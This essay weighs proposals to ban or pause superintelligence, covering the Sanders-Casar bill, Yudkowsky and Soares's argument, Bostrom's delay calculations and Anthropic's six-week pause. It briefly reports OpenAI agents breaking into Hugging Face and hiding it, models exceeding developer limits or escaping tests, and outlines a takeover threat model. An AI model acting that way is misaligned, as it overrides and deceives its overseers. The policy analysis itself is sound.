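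A ban in one country would therefore stop few attackers while developers elsewhere keep publishing model weights. But if no developer holds back, defenders will have less and less time to prepare. Only a restriction that also bound Chinese developers would give defenders much more time, and Saxe thinks the two governments will never agree on one.

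## Proposals to ban or pause superintelligence

Many supporters of a ban on superintelligence want an agreement that also binds China, which Saxe thinks is impossible. Superintelligence means AI that is better than people at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built it yet, so a ban need not take a tool away from anyone, whereas the order against Fable 5 did. A ban would give up whatever benefits such a system might have brought, but it might prevent human extinction. Both the benefits and the harm are far larger than in the other cases and much harder to estimate.

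In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and a long halt to AI research could put millions of families in the same position. Amodei nevertheless wants AI companies to slow down.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026. It would:

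- permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules and can review models
- require federal approval before a company deploys an advanced system
- direct the government to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere

Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, violators could in some cases go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

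The definition of superintelligence is the bill's weakest point. In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, apply the word to any system that meets one of two tests:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

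The second test is close to what people fear, but the first is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system only has to match people. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify if the comparison is with an average adult, though they don't if it is with the best specialist in every field. The wording about easy modification adds to the problem for open-weight models, which anyone can alter. A company whose managers risked prison would probably stay well below whatever threshold a court eventually set.

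The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. It reported that the bill also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits. A ban that applied only once superintelligence existed might come too late to enforce, which is a good reason to restrict precursors. But if a model already on sale has one of the traits, the ban would take away a product people use, and the comparison with Fable 5 would apply after all.

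Congress could avoid much of this by naming the dangerous abilities and the tests for them. Casar seems to have moved in that direction by prioritizing, according to Reason, a narrower ban for the next Congress on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. Even this ban would need a careful definition because, as Amodei points out, companies have for years used AI for mundane parts of the work, such as writing code that filters training data.

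### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers make an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training. They don't understand the result well enough to know what it is aiming at.
2. Training rewards behaviour, so the AI may end up with strange aims that merely happened to produce the right behaviour. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply none.
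3. A system far more intelligent than people, with aims of this kind, would have reasons to take the resources they live on and to stop them from interfering.
4. People would get only one attempt, because they couldn't correct the mistake after losing control.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) conclude that governments should ban advanced AI worldwide, along with research into better algorithms. They would also make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that their proposed treaty would have no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

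The argument depends mostly on the second and fourth steps. If researchers can detect and correct strange aims in weaker models, and the corrections still work in stronger ones, people get many attempts instead of one. Amodei believes something like this. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks careful training and better ways of looking inside models can make the risk "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares can't demonstrate their near-certainty either, because nobody has tested a superintelligence.

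People can support a ban without being nearly certain that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the Act, said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the present path.

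The sponsors rely more on recent events than on theory. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders, in his announcement, cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing.

### How a pause could backfire

A pause could also make a catastrophe more likely. AI researcher Nora Belrose made an early version of this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), predicting that a pause would push research into secrecy or into countries with looser rules, cause a sudden jump in AI ability later, and leave safety researchers with only weak models to study. Bostrom's paper lists more dangers, including giving governments too much power.

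If only the cautious companies stop, an incautious one will build the first superintelligence. The Act would partly solve this by binding every developer in the United States, but it would not bind developers in China. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and Chinese open-weight models are even closer behind on some measures. An American pause shorter than that lead would keep the United States ahead, but a permanent American ban would let a developer elsewhere build superintelligence first unless other countries joined the ban.

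*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that American developers should stop research on better AI as soon as possible, partly to convince China that they are serious about a deal. If China was determined to race anyway, the developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan gives up some of the American lead for an unknown chance of an agreement, but unlike a permanent national ban, it lets developers resume research if the talks fail.

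A ban on large training runs doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better algorithms, so chips and methods accumulate. Suppose developers would normally quadruple the computing used for their largest model each year. After a three-year pause, a developer could make a single 64-fold jump, and nobody would have had a chance to learn from the models in between. In Bostrom's most extreme version of this scenario, the pause lasts until people can build dangerous models on home computers, when no government could control them.

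Regulators could prevent the jump by ending the pause gradually. Under the Act, developers would still need approval for each advanced system after the pause, so the new department could insist on small steps, though only within its own jurisdiction. Yudkowsky and Soares would also restrict chips and algorithms, which deals with the problem more directly but requires much more intrusive enforcement.

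**Safety researchers lose the models they need.** This objection was stronger in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4 and weaker systems. A pause on new models now would leave them with the models of late 2026, which can carry out long tasks and have got past the limits their developers set. Researchers can study plenty of dangerous behaviour in these models without training anything stronger. But if the Act's broad definition made current models illegal to develop or deploy, researchers could lose the systems whose faults they most need to understand.

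In *AI for AI Safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. He hopes for a period in which AI systems can greatly speed up safety research but can't yet overpower people. Restraint is most valuable then, because developers can use the systems they have to make the next ones safer. If they rush through this period, they lose most of that help. Belrose's objection is therefore strong against an early pause but much weaker against a pause at this later stage. This stage is hard to recognise, since a model that can do excellent safety research may also be good at hiding its faults.

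**Enforcement concentrates power.** To enforce a lasting worldwide ban, governments would have to know who owns powerful chips and how the owners use them. Better algorithms would let people do more with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computers. Bostrom warns that this could end in a totalitarian system. An exemption for national security would create a different danger by moving the most advanced work into military programmes with less public oversight.

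Supporters of a ban can answer that superintelligence itself could concentrate power more than any inspection agency, since the company or government that controlled it might no longer need anyone else's cooperation. During a short pause, inspectors could focus on the enormous data centres that large training runs need, which use a great deal of electricity. This would interfere with far fewer people than tracking small collections of chips. A longer ban would be more dangerous to liberty, and more chips and algorithms would become available to anyone trying to evade it.

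### Bostrom's calculation of life expectancy

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness than like Russian roulette, the comparison many people make. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, so life expectancy would be about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

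(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

If people who survived the development of superintelligence could expect to live 1,400 years, developing it would raise life expectancy above the current 40 years as long as the chance of extinction was below about 97%. With a 50% chance of extinction, people could still expect 700 years.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, raising the average they have left to 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The result also depends on valuing the 1,000th year of life as much as the 50th. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left.

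### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after making superintelligence safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research reduces the risk by the same percentage each year. If P(t) is the risk that remains after t years, people alive today can expect to live:

40(1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − P(t))

The first part is the average number of years they live before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years they gain if they are alive at the launch and it succeeds.

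If the risk from launching superintelligence is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. But about one person in 40 dies during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of benefiting from a launch, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of benefiting by about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by five points, while the loss from deaths is little more than one point, so the best delay is over nine years.

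The table shows the best delay in this model for different starting risks. The second column gives the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | 69% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31 years |
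| 10% | 19% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in place of 31, an error that a reader found.)

If safety research achieves almost nothing, delaying superintelligence usually isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if the research works very fast, a short delay is enough. The longest delays are justified when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress.

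The best launch date also differs from person to person. With safety progress of 10% a year, the same formula implies that someone with 60 years left to live should wait until the risk falls to 13%, while someone with five years left should accept a 65% risk. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off, who are more often old or ill, is a reason to launch sooner.

He also expects a burst of progress in safety research once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year, so a risk of 20% would fall to about 10% in 1.3 years. A pause of the same length before the system existed, with the risk falling by 5% a year, would lower it only to about 19%. He therefore recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is within reach and pausing just before its full release. But these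 rates are assumptions, and the plan works only if the finished system is safe enough to study.

### Whose lives count

The table leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom does this deliberately, to see what follows if only existing people's interests matter, and says he wouldn't necessarily endorse that view overall. In a 2003 paper, he counted future generations and reached a very different result. Counting them can justify very long delays if the delays make extinction less likely.

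A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested a position between the two by asking how long people would wait if they were willing to give up part of their life expectancy for future generations. The table shows the answer for a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. The last row and the remaining risks come from applying Bostrom's formula in the same way.

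| Life expectancy given up | Years people can still expect | Delay | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,120 | 8 months | 19% |
| 10% | 1,008 | 11 years | 6% |
| 50% | 560 | 38 years | 0.4% |

A fairly small sacrifice lengthens the delay from months to more than a decade and cuts the risk of extinction by two-thirds. This is because people who die during the wait lose the chance of a very long life but humanity continues, whereas extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom's short delays are therefore a poor guide for anyone who gives the unborn much weight, unless safety research makes no progress or the wait brings comparable dangers.

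Jan Kulveit, another reader, objected that even existing people want more than extra years for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and in the surgery analogy the patient's wishes should count. Bostrom replied that people also want to save their parents, which favours a shorter wait. His reply answers the point about families but not the wish for humanity to continue, which he left for another paper. The analogy also hides the fact that a patient accepts the danger of an operation for himself, while a company that launches superintelligence accepts it for eight billion other people.

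Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality. If they had, people might have died out long ago. The comparison is a little unfair, because no earlier generation had a technology that many experts thought could end ageing within decades. But it shows how much the model allows one generation to risk.

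Several readers also doubted that people must choose between superintelligence and death at the usual age, since medicine might extend life without it, perhaps with help from weaker AI. Bostrom agreed that this would be a reason to wait longer. Others pointed out that the model treats extinction as the worst outcome, although a small group in control of superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A launch that kills nobody could still be a disaster, which makes the acceptable risk lower than in the table.

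Bostrom does not recommend a policy based on the model, because nobody can simply choose a launch date. A government that tried to impose an eight-month pause might end up with one that lasted eight years or that only careful companies obeyed.

### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

A small real-world test of a pause began in November 2026, when Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He says that no incident prompted the delay. At the same time, Anthropic announced a halt to general releases until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days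 before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The main reason for the small effect is probably that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Its staff can keep improving their methods, with help from existing models, and use the improvements when training starts.

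| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, which Amodei wants to make law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A short wait that applies to every new model therefore does more than a longer delay to one training run, because it slows how quickly each model helps build the next. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty and assume that developers keep to the waiting period throughout. The estimate for the longer waiting period also assumes that it covers every small improvement to a model from January 2027.

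The two to three days measure how much time the delay gives the rest of the world, which wasn't Anthropic's main reason for it. The extra weeks are worthwhile if they stop a foreign government from stealing the model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the security work succeeded. The delay also seems to do little harm, since most users can keep using existing models during the weeks they wait for the next one.

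The halt to releases could be worse for users because it has no fixed end. It is aimed at misuse by customers and does little about a model that escapes from a test inside the company. The delay to training and the 14-day wait are more relevant to that danger.

### One company's pause and an agreement among all

Bostrom sees some advantages in a pause by a single leading company. It needs no new regulator, and it can't easily become permanent, because the company loses its reason to wait when a rival catches up. But the leader can wait only as long as its lead lasts. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a six-week pause a real sacrifice for Anthropic, though it leaves little time to solve hard safety problems.

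The benefit of a short pause depends on how quickly safety research progresses. Suppose the United States used up a one-year lead over China by pausing, starting from a risk of 50%. If safety research cut that risk by 90% during the year, 5% would remain, compared with 45% if it cut the risk by only 10%.

Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how long developers need to make superintelligence safe. Amodei seems to think that they can make the risk very small mainly by slowing down in the United States. Lifland doubts that they are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI to help them. If Lifland is right, the United States can't gain enough time alone and needs an agreement with China.

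An agreement among all the leading developers would let each wait without falling behind. It would also deal with the unilateralist's curse, since the most optimistic developer could no longer decide for everyone. But each developer would have to believe that the others had stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September 2026 that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies deciding for themselves when to slow down.

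Anthropic suggested such an arrangement in June 2026, loosely modeled on intermediate-range nuclear missile treaties. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company offered few specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that it was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic's later delay is some evidence that the call was genuine, though the delay committed the company to much less than a treaty would.

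Bostrom describes a more modest agreement that might be easier to check. The United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period of a few months, and inspectors would confirm that the biggest AI data centres were idle. They wouldn't catch a small hidden project, but such a project would probably need longer than that to overtake the leaders. Under a permanent ban, inspectors would have to find every hidden project for decades, while better algorithms made each one easier to hide.

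A fixed period protects against a pause that lasts too long. When one company pauses alone, competition eventually forces it to decide whether to resume. A worldwide agreement would remove that pressure, and if every country had to approve a return to training, one could block it after the danger had passed. The signatories could avoid this by making the pause expire on a set date unless they agreed to renew it. But a country that wanted to start racing again could then refuse to renew it, so the expiry date would have to allow enough time for the safety work.
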